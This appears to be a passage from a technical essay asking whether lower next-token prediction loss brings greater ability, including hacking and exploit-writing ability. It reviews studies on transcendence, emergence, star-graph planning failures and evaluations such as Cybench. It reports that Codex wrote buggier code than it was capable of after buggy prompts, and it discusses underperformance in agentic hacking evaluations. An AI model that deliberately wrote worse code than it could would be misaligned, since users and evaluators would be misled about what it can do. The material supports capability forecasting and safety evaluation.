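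For a model that training can actually produce, the omission has the opposite effect. If nothing earlier in the text distinguishes the 40 approaches, the best possible prediction spreads its probability evenly over all of them. The loss there is ln 40, or 3.7 nats, and further training can't reduce it. The model may learn an excellent list of things to try, but it learns little about using the target's responses to narrow the list down. The list can still be valuable if the model gets repeated attempts and a way to check them.

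Other text records failures. People post failed commands on forums when they ask for help, developers argue in bug trackers over fixes that didn't work, and automated tests produce long logs of errors. A model can learn from these how programs respond to mistakes and how people recover. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this material concerns hacking, because companies publish only general descriptions of their training text.

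### People and models at the same game

Yudkowsky's argument implies that models could become better than people at predicting text, and by then they already had. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) gave people the same task that models are trained on. Sixty participants went through random passages of web text, guessing each next token and then seeing the right answer. They made 18,530 guesses in total.

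The human players were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 56% on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has about 1,400 times fewer parameters than GPT-3, did better than every human player. Practice didn't help much. Seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap came from how models divide text. People aren't used to guessing fragments of words, and when Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They couldn't say how much of the narrowing came from removing fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

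Training rewards giving the real next token a high probability, even when it isn't the likeliest one, so a second experiment estimated people's perplexity. This is the prediction loss expressed as an effective number of equally likely choices, and lower is better. Because people can't state a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, 54 participants saw a passage and two possible next tokens, one real and one from a small model, and said how confident they were in each. Their estimated perplexity was worse than that of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. This result is less secure than the first experiment's because it covered only 120 positions in the text, some participants found the scoring confusing, and people who are poor at stating probabilities would do badly even if they understood the text well.

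These small models were nevertheless worse than people at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor must assign the right probability to each one. Much of what helps with this, such as knowing how common a surname is or what conventions a particular website follows, has little to do with writing well. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the models' advantage at prediction may come from storing more general knowledge than a person can, and that good predictors might still be poor at planning.

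So human performance doesn't limit how well a model can score at prediction. But GPT-3 predicted ordinary web text far better than people do, when language models could hardly find a vulnerability. A model can be better than people at predicting the average token without having the expert skill needed to predict certain rare tokens, and the reply to the numbered argument relies on those rare tokens.

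### Beating the authors of the training text

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses theory and chess to study whether a predictor can do better work than the people it learned from. The paper calls it transcendence when a model trained only to predict the output of several experts earns a higher average reward than the best of them.

They begin with a proof that this can't happen in the simplest case. Suppose there are k experts, each equally likely to have produced any given piece of the data. The best predictor then gives every output the average of the experts' probabilities. If the model samples from these probabilities, its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

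R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k

In mathematical form, the imitation argument from the previous section is that an average can't exceed its largest member. The argument is correct under its assumptions.

Lowering the temperature, a small change in how the model chooses its output, removes the limit. Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the more probable options. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its probabilities as they stand, and near 0 it almost always takes the most probable option. At low temperature the model in effect takes a majority vote among the experts.

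Suppose ten chess players face a position with one good move. Each player finds it 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six mistakes, each equally often. The best predictor of their moves gives the good move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At a temperature of 1, it plays the good move 40% of the time, as the players do, and near 0 it plays it every time. Now suppose the position contains a trap that seven players always fall into and three always avoid. The model avoids the trap 30% of the time at a temperature of 1, and never does near 0. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players, so it removes mistakes they make independently but makes shared mistakes more common.

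To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained small models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the text of human chess games character by character. The games came from a collection of about a billion on the website Lichess, and each model trained only on games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no board, rules or player ratings. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker levels, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

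Near a temperature of 0, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The model with a limit of 1500 didn't outperform the players it had learned from. For the lowest-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of positions in which it chose Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6% to 29.6%. Its average estimated chance of winning rose only from 37.8% to 40.0%, but the gain was concentrated in a few positions where a blunder would have greatly reduced that chance.

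Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players differ less in their mistakes. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random slips, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random slips. They found that players' moves varied less in the higher-rated data, though they could measure this only in common positions, such as openings. Another possible explanation is that a model of this size can't play much better than 1500, since both successful models stopped at about that level. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their result shows only that a model can remove errors, not that it can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

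A follow-up by several of the same researchers looks for other ways to beat the authors. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, invented a world of fictional people and places, so that no model could know the facts in advance. They then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and wrote paragraphs about them, and trained existing language models on the paragraphs. They distinguish three ways of surpassing the experts:

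| Way of surpassing the experts | What the training text must contain | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denoising: errors cancel out | Many experts whose errors are independent | With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly |
| Selection: the model follows whoever knows the subject | Experts who write mostly about what they know | With enough experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts, accuracy was nearly perfect |
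| Generalisation: the model combines facts that no single expert knew together | Many examples of facts being combined | 34% correct, against 20% for simple shortcuts |

Selection doesn't depend on low temperature in the way that denoising does, because it drops the assumption that every expert is equally likely to have written any passage. For two experts a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

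E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the probability that this expert is the one who wrote about it, and E is the average over questions. The condition requires each expert to write more often about the questions they answer better. It fails if people write most about what they understand least.

Generalisation was by far the hardest. One expert might know where a person was born and another might know who governs that town, so neither could name the governor of the person's birthplace. The model could recall nearly all of the separate facts but usually couldn't combine them in one step, even after 80,000 examples of combinations that individual experts did know. More varied phrasing raised the score from 34% to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%, because each step was then a fact that one of the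 experts knew.

Hacking probably benefits most from selection. Some people write about flaws in websites, others about operating systems or encryption, and a model trained on all their writing could be competent in more fields than any one person. Combining weaknesses from different fields is closer to generalisation. Models benefit from writing out intermediate steps, which suggests that they would combine weaknesses better by reasoning at length than by answering immediately.

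Denoising looks less useful for finding zero-day vulnerabilities. When a flaw survives for years in code that many programmers have read, they have all made the same mistake, and most of what they wrote treats the code as sound. As with the chess trap, a majority vote would miss the flaw. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover skill discovery. The experiments therefore show that a predictor can outperform its best individual author, but they leave open how far it can go beyond what its authors collectively knew.

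In 2026 results where a model outperforms its teacher, the training often involved more than prediction. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) reports that chess models called C1 outplayed Gemini-3-Flash, the language model that had supplied their worked reasoning. Their training also included reinforcement learning on checked results, so imitation alone can't explain the improvement over Gemini-3-Flash.

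### When good prediction means worse code

Better prediction does no harm to the work in any of these cases, but it can when the text so far is bad, because the most likely continuation of bad work is more bad work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on Codex, reports that the model wrote buggier code than it was capable of when prompts contained subtle bugs. The effect grew with model size, and the paper warns that more data, parameters and training would probably make it worse.

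The prediction loss should produce this effect. Suppose half of all programmers are careful and put a bug in 5% of their functions, while the other half are careless and put one in 30%. Without further information, the next function has a 17.5% chance of containing a bug. If the previous function had one, the author is probably careless, and the chance rises to 26%. A model that detects the bug and predicts well will write a buggy function 26% of the time. A weaker model that can't detect the bug will stay at 17.5%, and so writes better code. The numbers are made up, but the example shows how a larger model could be more affected by earlier bugs.

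The Codex paper treats this as a failure of alignment, meaning the model could have written better code but didn't. A low success rate after a bad prompt therefore doesn't show that next-token prediction failed to teach the skill. Yudkowsky's point about predicting errors is another reason for this caution.

Most later studies have also found that flawed code misleads models. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested models on two sets of programming problems, one with altered operators and one drawn from real user submissions. Potential bugs in the given code significantly worsened the completions in both sets, and attempts to correct for them afterwards closed only part of the gap. In an example from *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026), GPT-4o had to adapt code containing a wrong operator that looked consistent with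 the lines around it, and it gave the wrong token a probability of 100%. When the researchers blanked out the operator, or replaced it with a bug that didn't fit the surrounding code, the model got it right. It was able to write the correct code, but the original context misled it. This is only one example, but it is close to the original Codex finding.

Models can also reproduce bugs because those bugs were in their training text. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the code leading up to 546 known bugs in public Java projects and had them write the next line. GPT-4 was right 12.27% of the time, compared with 29.85% on normal code. On average, 44.44% of the models' buggy lines were identical to the original bug, and 82.61% of GPT-4o's were. The preceding code didn't have to contain a bug, so the models may have reproduced the faulty version from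 memory. Guo and colleagues judged each line by its resemblance to the buggy and corrected versions instead of running it, so they could have missed correct code that looked different.

*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) groups its cases by what the training text contained. The models it tested produced buggy versions of code more often than corrected ones in every group, especially when the training text contained only the bug. Yet some measures of the probabilities that the same models assigned, such as the probability of the least likely token, consistently favoured the corrected version.

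*SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools, provides some contrary evidence. Its experiments tested whether recent models copy a vulnerability after seeing one insecure example, and they generally didn't. However, the models were given an example rather than a half-finished file to continue, and the functions were short, at no more than 2,000 characters. Post-training may also have made recent models less likely to continue a text as its author would.

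In hacking tasks, the risk that a model performs below its ability is greatest when it works as an agent over many steps, because the text it continues then includes its own failed attempts. A model that has only been pretrained might continue that text as an unskilled author would, and so keep failing, even if it could succeed from a fresh start. A tester can check for this by removing the failed attempts from the context and running the model again.

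## Whether lower prediction loss means better task performance

If the mismatch between prediction loss and the task objective mattered a great deal, developers would often lower a model's loss and find the model no better at mathematics, programming or hacking. Researchers have checked this for many ordinary tasks by training families of models and comparing their losses with their task scores.

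Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that loss and scores moved closely together. They pretrained more than 30 models on one mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, had the longest training, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each, and Du and colleagues tested them about every 43 billion tokens along the way. The others had between 300 million and 6 billion parameters and learned from 33 to 500 billion tokens. None had any post-training. The tests were 12 sets of questions, which fell into two groups:

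| Tests | What happened as the loss fell | Rank correlation of loss and score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight sets on facts, reading and common sense | Scores improved from the start | −0.947 to −0.996 |
| Two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems | Scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then climbed | −0.804 to −0.975 |

A rank correlation of −1 would mean that a lower loss always went with a higher score. Strong correlations are unsurprising here, because loss falls and most abilities improve during any training run. Comparing models of different sizes is more informative. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly scored about the same if their losses were equal. Loss predicted scores better than the amount of computing power used in training did.

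The second group of tests shows abilities appearing at a threshold. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had already used the word "emergent" for abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Du and colleagues defined emergence by loss instead of size:

score above guessing = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the prediction loss, η is the threshold, and f gives higher scores for lower losses. The paper suggests that the tests in the second group have a threshold because they are harder. The value of 2.2 applies only to the paper's mixture of text and its tokenizer. The paper also warns that larger models may not bring further thresholds.

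These results count against a strong reading of premise 3. The loss formula has no term for solving maths problems, yet lowering the loss produced models that solved more of them. However, a developer whose model had a loss of 2.3 would have seen no progress in mathematics and could not have told from the scores that progress was about to begin.

### Equal loss, unequal results

Models with the same prediction loss can still differ in task performance. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated artificial text from processes with known probabilities, which let them calculate the lowest loss any model could reach. They trained models of up to 730 million parameters to near that minimum, then adapted them to classification tasks. Performance on these tasks kept improving after the pre-training loss had levelled off, and larger models did better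 than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Liu and colleagues also devised a training method that deliberately worsened later performance without raising the loss.

Their most extreme case was an imaginary look-up table that holds the correct probability for every word, so no model could have a lower loss. But a simple classifier did worse with the table's probabilities than with the internal features of a trained model.

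Liu and colleagues studied models that fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides, and the largest language models of the time were far from their minimum loss. The experiment also tests only how models perform after further training. Two models at the minimum make the same predictions on the text they learned from, so they would complete such text equally well, but they represent what they have learned differently, which matters when they are trained further. Since every leading model has post-training, this difference in representation could affect hacking ability without showing up in the pretraining loss.

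More recent work has found discrepancies in ordinary language models too. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small during training. Lower loss usually went with better later performance, but the setting with the lowest loss did not always lead to the best later performance. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers, yet did slightly worse on tasks. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a robotics paper, cites research showing that longer pretraining can make later fine-tuning less successful.

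*Nexus* (2026) offers an explanation of how two training runs can reach the same loss and differ in performance. How much each small step of training lowers the loss on a task depends on how far the direction that helps with the task agrees with the one that lowers the pretraining loss:

change in task loss / change in pretraining loss = (g_task · g_pre) / (g_pre · g_pre)

Here g_pre and g_task are gradients, which measure how much each loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the ratio is positive, a training step that improves prediction of the training text also improves task performance. If it is zero, the step has no effect on task performance, and if it is negative, the step makes it worse. Two runs can therefore reach the same pretraining loss but improve at the task by different amounts. The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent,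 but it describes how a by-product in the sense of step 4 can arise and why its size can vary.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, found that such differences between runs matter little compared with the training text. The choice of pretraining data determined how a model's loss on one body of text related to its loss on others and on tasks, while model size, the tokenizer and even large differences in architecture generally had limited effects. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, assume that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss have the same capabilities. They take this stronger claim from earlier work and don't test it.

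Lower loss doesn't always mean better task performance, but most of the exceptions involve small differences in loss. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two versions of a model with 130 million parameters whose losses differed by 0.017. The version with the lower loss won four of seven tests, but its average score was 41.7%, against 42.0% for the other. A difference in loss that small doesn't show which model is better. This is consistent with the finding of Du and colleagues that large reductions in loss bring large gains in performance.

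### How often the trend is smooth

Developers also want to use the trend from smaller models to predict a larger model's score before they train it. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often this would work. On 18 tasks (39%), scores followed a smooth trend that was nearly straight after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, got worse as the loss improved, or showed no trend.

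Tasks where scores jump suddenly or improve unevenly also count as irregular, so the 39% figure doesn't mean that lower loss failed to help on the other 61%. But on some tasks better predictors did worse, and nobody could have known this from the loss alone.

Some irregularities came from how researchers ran their tests. On a set of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used different models and a different number of answer choices. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend, apparently because its models' losses were too similar, and the trend was clearer in a study with a wider range of losses. So the lack of a smooth trend in a small study is weak evidence that loss and ability are unrelated.

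### Steady prediction and sudden success

Simple arithmetic can produce a sudden jump from steady progress. Suppose a task takes n steps, every step must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its success rate is then pⁿ. For a task of 100 steps:

| Chance of getting a step right (p) | Loss per step (−ln p) | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 100 right |
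| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 90 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 99 | 36.6% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99.9 | 90.5% |

The values in the loss column hold if each step is a single token and only one token is correct. From the first row to the second, the loss falls by less than 0.1 nats and the model gets nine more steps right, but its success rate rises from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3.

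A small test would not show the early progress. *Cybench* (2024), a widely used test of hacking ability, has 40 capture-the-flag tasks. If each task took 100 steps, a model with p = 0.90 that tried every task once would have about a 0.1% chance of solving even one. A later model with p = 0.99 would solve about 15. Someone who saw only the two scores might conclude that the later model had gained a new ability.

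Retrying greatly changes the result of this calculation. If tries are independent, an agent that gets a step right 90% of the time and notices when it has failed will get past 99% of steps with a second try and 99.9% with a third. The three rows of the table therefore also describe a single model with one, two or three tries at each step. This is one reason a model's hacking ability depends so much on whether it can see and respond to the target's output.

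In real tasks, some steps are much harder than others, and a model that can't do one of them will fail however reliable it is on the rest, just as one decisive token made Model D likely to fail in the earlier example. Mistakes also tend to occur together, because a wrong belief about the target can cause errors in every step that relies on it.

### The dispute over sudden gains

The formula comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), a well-known criticism of the idea of emergence. The paper argues that sudden gains usually result from how researchers score answers. It acknowledges that the steps aren't independent, but reports that the formula fitted the general pattern.

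Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on arithmetic, using four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. When only a completely correct answer counted, the ability to add four-digit numbers seemed to appear abruptly in the larger models. When they instead counted how many tokens of the same answers were wrong, performance improved smoothly with size. They then generated more test questions and found that even the small models got some answers completely right. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

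Du and colleagues replied that the threshold in their exam results remained when they used a different measure. The probability that each model gave to the correct option can rise gradually, but it still began to rise only when the loss fell below about 2.2. They also objected to the Brier score, a smooth measure that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. It adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities, so lower scores are better. On questions with four options, a model that is always certain of the first option averages 1.5, while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions. A model's score can therefore improve smoothly just because the model has learned to be less confident.

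Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, tested five families of models on 12 sets of multiple-choice questions. On one set of science questions, the probability of the correct answer rose reliably with computing power, with a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they also took the wrong options into account, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and accuracy correlated with computing power even less closely.

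A model can have lower prediction loss and still do worse at a task. Suppose one model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and a wrong answer 1%, so it chooses the right one. A second model gives them 4% and 5%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 3.2 nats instead of 3.9, but it chooses the wrong answer. The same thing can happen when a model writes code, because it may give a plausible line that doesn't work a higher probability than a correct one.

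Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares many models that differed only in their random starting conditions, testing whether they could add longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many sizes, the models fell into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, with few in between. If a developer trains one model of each size, improvement may therefore look smooth or sudden, depending on which group each model ends up in. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that smoother measures remove some but not all of the reported jumps.

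For hacking, the choice of measure matters more than the word "mirage" suggests. An attacker who gets 99 of 100 steps right and then fails hasn't got in. If success is what matters, a sudden rise in the success rate is a real change in what the model can do, even if the skill behind it grew steadily. Smoother measures still give useful warning, because a tester who records how far each attempt gets can see progress while the success rate is still zero.

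### Average loss and exploit writing

Developers usually report the average loss over a broad body of text. Du and colleagues distinguish this from the total loss on a particular answer, which determines the model's chance of writing exactly that answer, as in the three-model example. An exploit is one such answer, and exploits make up very little of pretraining text. The average loss therefore indicates how well a model predicts exploits only to the extent that those predictions improve along with its predictions of other text.

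Whether lower loss means better task performance depends on the mixture of training text. Code made up 10% of the English text that Du and colleagues used, or about 8% of all the text if the Chinese part contained none. Suppose two models have the same average loss of 2.00 nats on such a mixture, but the first has a loss of 1.00 on code and the second 1.50. The second model can make up the difference by being only about 0.04 nats better on the other 92%. Exploits are a far smaller share of the text than code, so a model could be much worse at predicting them with almost no effect on its average loss.

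Models trained on the same mixture are less likely to differ in this way, because code made up the same share of their training data. This may be why loss predicts performance so well within one family of models and less well between families. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text and other documents, C4 and RedPajama, by their ability to answer questions about a conversation. When they measured loss on ordinary web text, the RedPajama models appeared to reach good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. The order reversed when they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, even though the models and their scores were the same.

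Deliberately leaving out part of the training text also shows how much the mixture matters. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out dangerous material suppressed the corresponding abilities in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, and that further training on up to 305 million tokens didn't easily restore them. The experiment didn't concern hacking, which would be harder to filter out because so much of it relies on ordinary programming knowledge. But a developer who removed writing about exploits might well produce a model with a normal average loss and unusually poor hacking skills. Most leading AI developers do some basic filtering of their data for safety, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

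### Evidence from security tests

The most direct test would compare the pretraining loss of many base models with their success at writing exploits. A search of preprints up to late 2026 found no such study. AI companies have the necessary models and may have made the comparison privately.

The closest work on hacking, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), forecasts Cybench scores from release dates. It uses a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which reflects how often people prefer its answers to those of other models, and then uses that rating to predict its Cybench score. This can be a useful way to forecast, but a release date stands in for everything that developers had improved by then, including the training text, the amount of pretraining and the post-training.

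Tan, Cui and colleagues claim in *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) that beyond a certain size, larger models become worse at security tasks. They argue that a good predictor internally corrects anything unusual in its input, and so loses the signs of an attack. If they were right, better prediction would eventually harm security work. In their first experiment, the average internal representations of normal and malicious web requests grew closer together as models in one family grew larger. In their second, 12 models were tested on security judgement using code, network traffic, logs and records of agents' actions, and those of intermediate size did best.

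This is weak evidence. The mathematical argument assumes that a model makes its decision only from the corrected version of the input, but real language models can also use the original. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula that produces the peak is also an assumption. Two groups of representations can have closer averages and still be easy to tell apart if each group is also less spread out. The 12 models differed in much more than size, so the test can't isolate the effect of size. Tan and colleagues also measured how threat recognition varies with parameter count, and we can infer little from this about how exploit writing varies with loss.

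### Separating pretraining from post-training

Hacking scores have risen over successive generations of models. Later generations have generally had better pretraining, but they have also had more post-training, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that better prediction caused the rise.

Post-training can greatly improve task performance. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that it raised the mathematical reasoning score of SmolLM3, a small open model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. The pretraining was the same for both scores, so differences in pretraining loss can't explain the gain. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the test, because SmolLM3's post-training included practice questions from the same collection.

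The opposite comparison keeps post-training the same and varies pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with chess in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, fine-tuned them on worked examples, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model was rewarded only if every move in its solution was correct. Among models with the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles on the first attempt. Models trained on more games also improved faster under reinforcement learning.

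Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text. The longer the model was pretrained, the better it did after the same reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that a base model's pass@k on maths problems also predicts its results after reinforcement learning. In these settings, what a model learns through prediction contributes to its later success, so the correlation isn't only a side effect of more post-training.

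This still doesn't show how much of a finished model's ability comes from each stage. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that developers can expect to reach after post-training, for a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six tasks, this estimated limit stayed fairly stable over time, which suggests that pretraining largely determined what was attainable on those tasks. But the limit reflects only what developers have achieved so far, and a new post-training method could raise it.

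The corresponding experiment for hacking would start with several base models trained on the same text to different losses. A developer would test each model, give them all the same post-training on security tasks, and test them again. If the models with lower losses did better both times, pretraining would account for part of their performance. If all the models did badly at first and about equally well afterwards, post-training would account for most of it.

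## Failures traced to next-token training

A model can also fail because training never teaches it to predict the decisive token, however much correct text it learns from. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small puzzle that produces this failure. Their result is the best technical evidence that next-token training can block a skill, because the puzzle is simple, the training examples are plentiful, and the same network succeeds after a slight change to the training.

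### A puzzle with one hard decision

The puzzle is a graph, a set of numbered points joined by arrows. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives a list of the arrows in random order, the starting point and the goal, and must write out the path between them. Here is a small example with three paths from point 7:

- 7 → 12 → 31 → 58
- 7 → 44 → 9 → 26
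- 7 → 63 → 80 → 15

If the goal is 26, the answer is 7, 44, 9, 26. The model gets only nine separate arrows in jumbled order, not paths laid out like this. Each puzzle has new numbers, so the answer to one doesn't help with the next.

The only real decision is the first step, to 12, 44 or 63, and the numbers themselves don't show which is right. The easy way to find out is to work backwards from 26. The only arrow into 26 comes from 9, and the only arrow into 9 comes from 44, so the first step must be to 44.

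With teacher forcing, however, the model trains each prediction on the true path so far, which makes the later steps trivial:

| Token to predict | Part of the answer already visible | Easy way to predict it | Loss after learning the easy way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 | 7 | None | ln 3 = 1.10 |
| 9 | 7, 44 | Follow the only arrow out of 44 | About 0 |
| 26 | 7, 44, 9 | Follow the only arrow out of 9 | About 0 |

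Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it. The shortcut does harm because cross-entropy training pushes up the true token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Once the shortcut lets the model predict 9 and 26 with near certainty, it learns almost nothing more from those tokens. Yet they are the intermediate results of working backwards, and could have helped the model learn the method.

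That leaves the first step, which still has a loss of 1.10. This loss gives training little guidance, because a model that does most of the backward search correctly but makes one mistake ends up at an arbitrary point and predicts no better than guessing. Suppose the search takes four operations and the network could learn any of ten at each stage. Only one combination in 10,000 is the full method, and being close to it doesn't lower the loss. Hash inversion presents the same obstacle, but unlike hash inversion, this puzzle can be solved by a very short program.

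Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 puzzles until they fitted the training examples, then tested them on new puzzles of the same shape. These are the results for GPT-2 Large, which had already had ordinary pretraining, on paths of five points including the start:

| Training | 2 paths | 5 paths | 10 paths | 20 paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected from guessing | 50% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
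| Ordinary next-token prediction | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| Next-token prediction with the path written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| True path hidden from the model during training | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 0.0% |

A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, a network with a different design, also did no better than guessing under ordinary training. For the last row, the researchers replaced the visible part of the answer with blanks, so the model had to predict the whole path from the list of arrows. This removes the shortcut but makes the task harder to learn. The small models mostly failed, and GPT-2 Large failed on the largest graph.

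Two further tests support this explanation. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When the researchers trained GPT-2 Large on only the first step of each path, it still did no better than guessing. The first step was therefore already hard to learn on its own, and the shortcut removes the help that the later steps could have given.

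Training on backwards paths also used next-token prediction, with the same loss and the same information, and it succeeded almost perfectly. The loss formula alone therefore can't explain the failure. The failure comes from combining that formula with text that puts the hard decision before the steps that explain it.

A later study, *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), found the same failure on graphs with five paths, where next-token models stayed at about 20% accuracy. Diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens in various orders, did much better, but their training was unstable, and in some runs they never learned the task.

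### How many steps a model can plan silently

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested only small models, and their shortest paths had four points after the start. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested shorter paths and much larger models. They asked only for the first step and didn't let the models write anything before answering, so any planning had to happen within the network. When they trained a model on puzzles of a single depth, they counted that depth as solved if the model did detectably better than guessing.

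| Model | Greatest depth solved |
| --- | --- |
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples in the prompt | 7 |

The failure is therefore partial, whereas the earlier paper had suggested it was complete. Both papers found that small models fail at a depth of four. Larger models did much better with more paths but only slightly better with longer ones. Even GPT-4o managed only two more steps than a network with 1.6 million parameters. The figure for GPT-5.4 is less certain because outsiders can't fine-tune that model, and Xu and colleagues treat the figure as a lower bound on what training could achieve.

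The models seem to struggle mainly with discovering the method. Models that trained directly on puzzles of depth six, seven or eight never beat guessing, but models that trained on depth five could then solve some puzzles of those depths. Saparov and colleagues had earlier trained small transformers on a mix of shallow and deep puzzles, and these models handled at least 15 steps with near-perfect accuracy. They apparently learned the operation on easy puzzles and repeated it on hard ones. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the backward search before answering, the models solved puzzles of depth 20, the greatest depth tested, after only 20 training updates.

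### Errors that pile up during generation

People often confuse the star-graph failure with an older criticism, which concerns how models generate text. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a model writing one token at a time will almost inevitably go wrong in a long answer. Suppose each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

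P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

This is the earlier formula for a task of many steps, pⁿ, applied to single tokens. With an error rate e of 1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct only about 0.004% of the time. Better training can reduce e but not eliminate it. LeCun's slides, as quoted in a trade-press report, PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, call the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" and state that the formula assumes independent errors.

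This problem differs from the one in the star graph. There, a model that has learned only the shortcut goes wrong at the first step, so accumulated small errors can't explain its failure. To check this, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave a small transformer the correct first step on paths of up to 40 points, and it completed nearly all of them. Its chance of making no mistakes fell exponentially with path length, as LeCun's formula predicts, but errors were so rare that this hardly mattered. Conversely, a model that has learned to plan correctly could still spoil a long answer through occasional errors.

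Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra and questions the assumptions. The formula needs errors to be unrecoverable as well as independent, and whether trained systems with checkers behave like that is a matter for measurement. A simple extension shows how much depends on it. If the model notices and repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes

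P(correct) = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

With e = 1% and r = 95%, the chance of producing 1,000 tokens without an unrepaired error rises from 0.004% to 61%. The decline is still exponential, but it is slow enough for long tasks to be feasible. Repair also changes what counts as correct, since an answer that contains a mistake and its correction can still reach the right result.

A second reply is that most tokens carry little risk. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or knowledge, and the rest, which the surrounding words largely determine:

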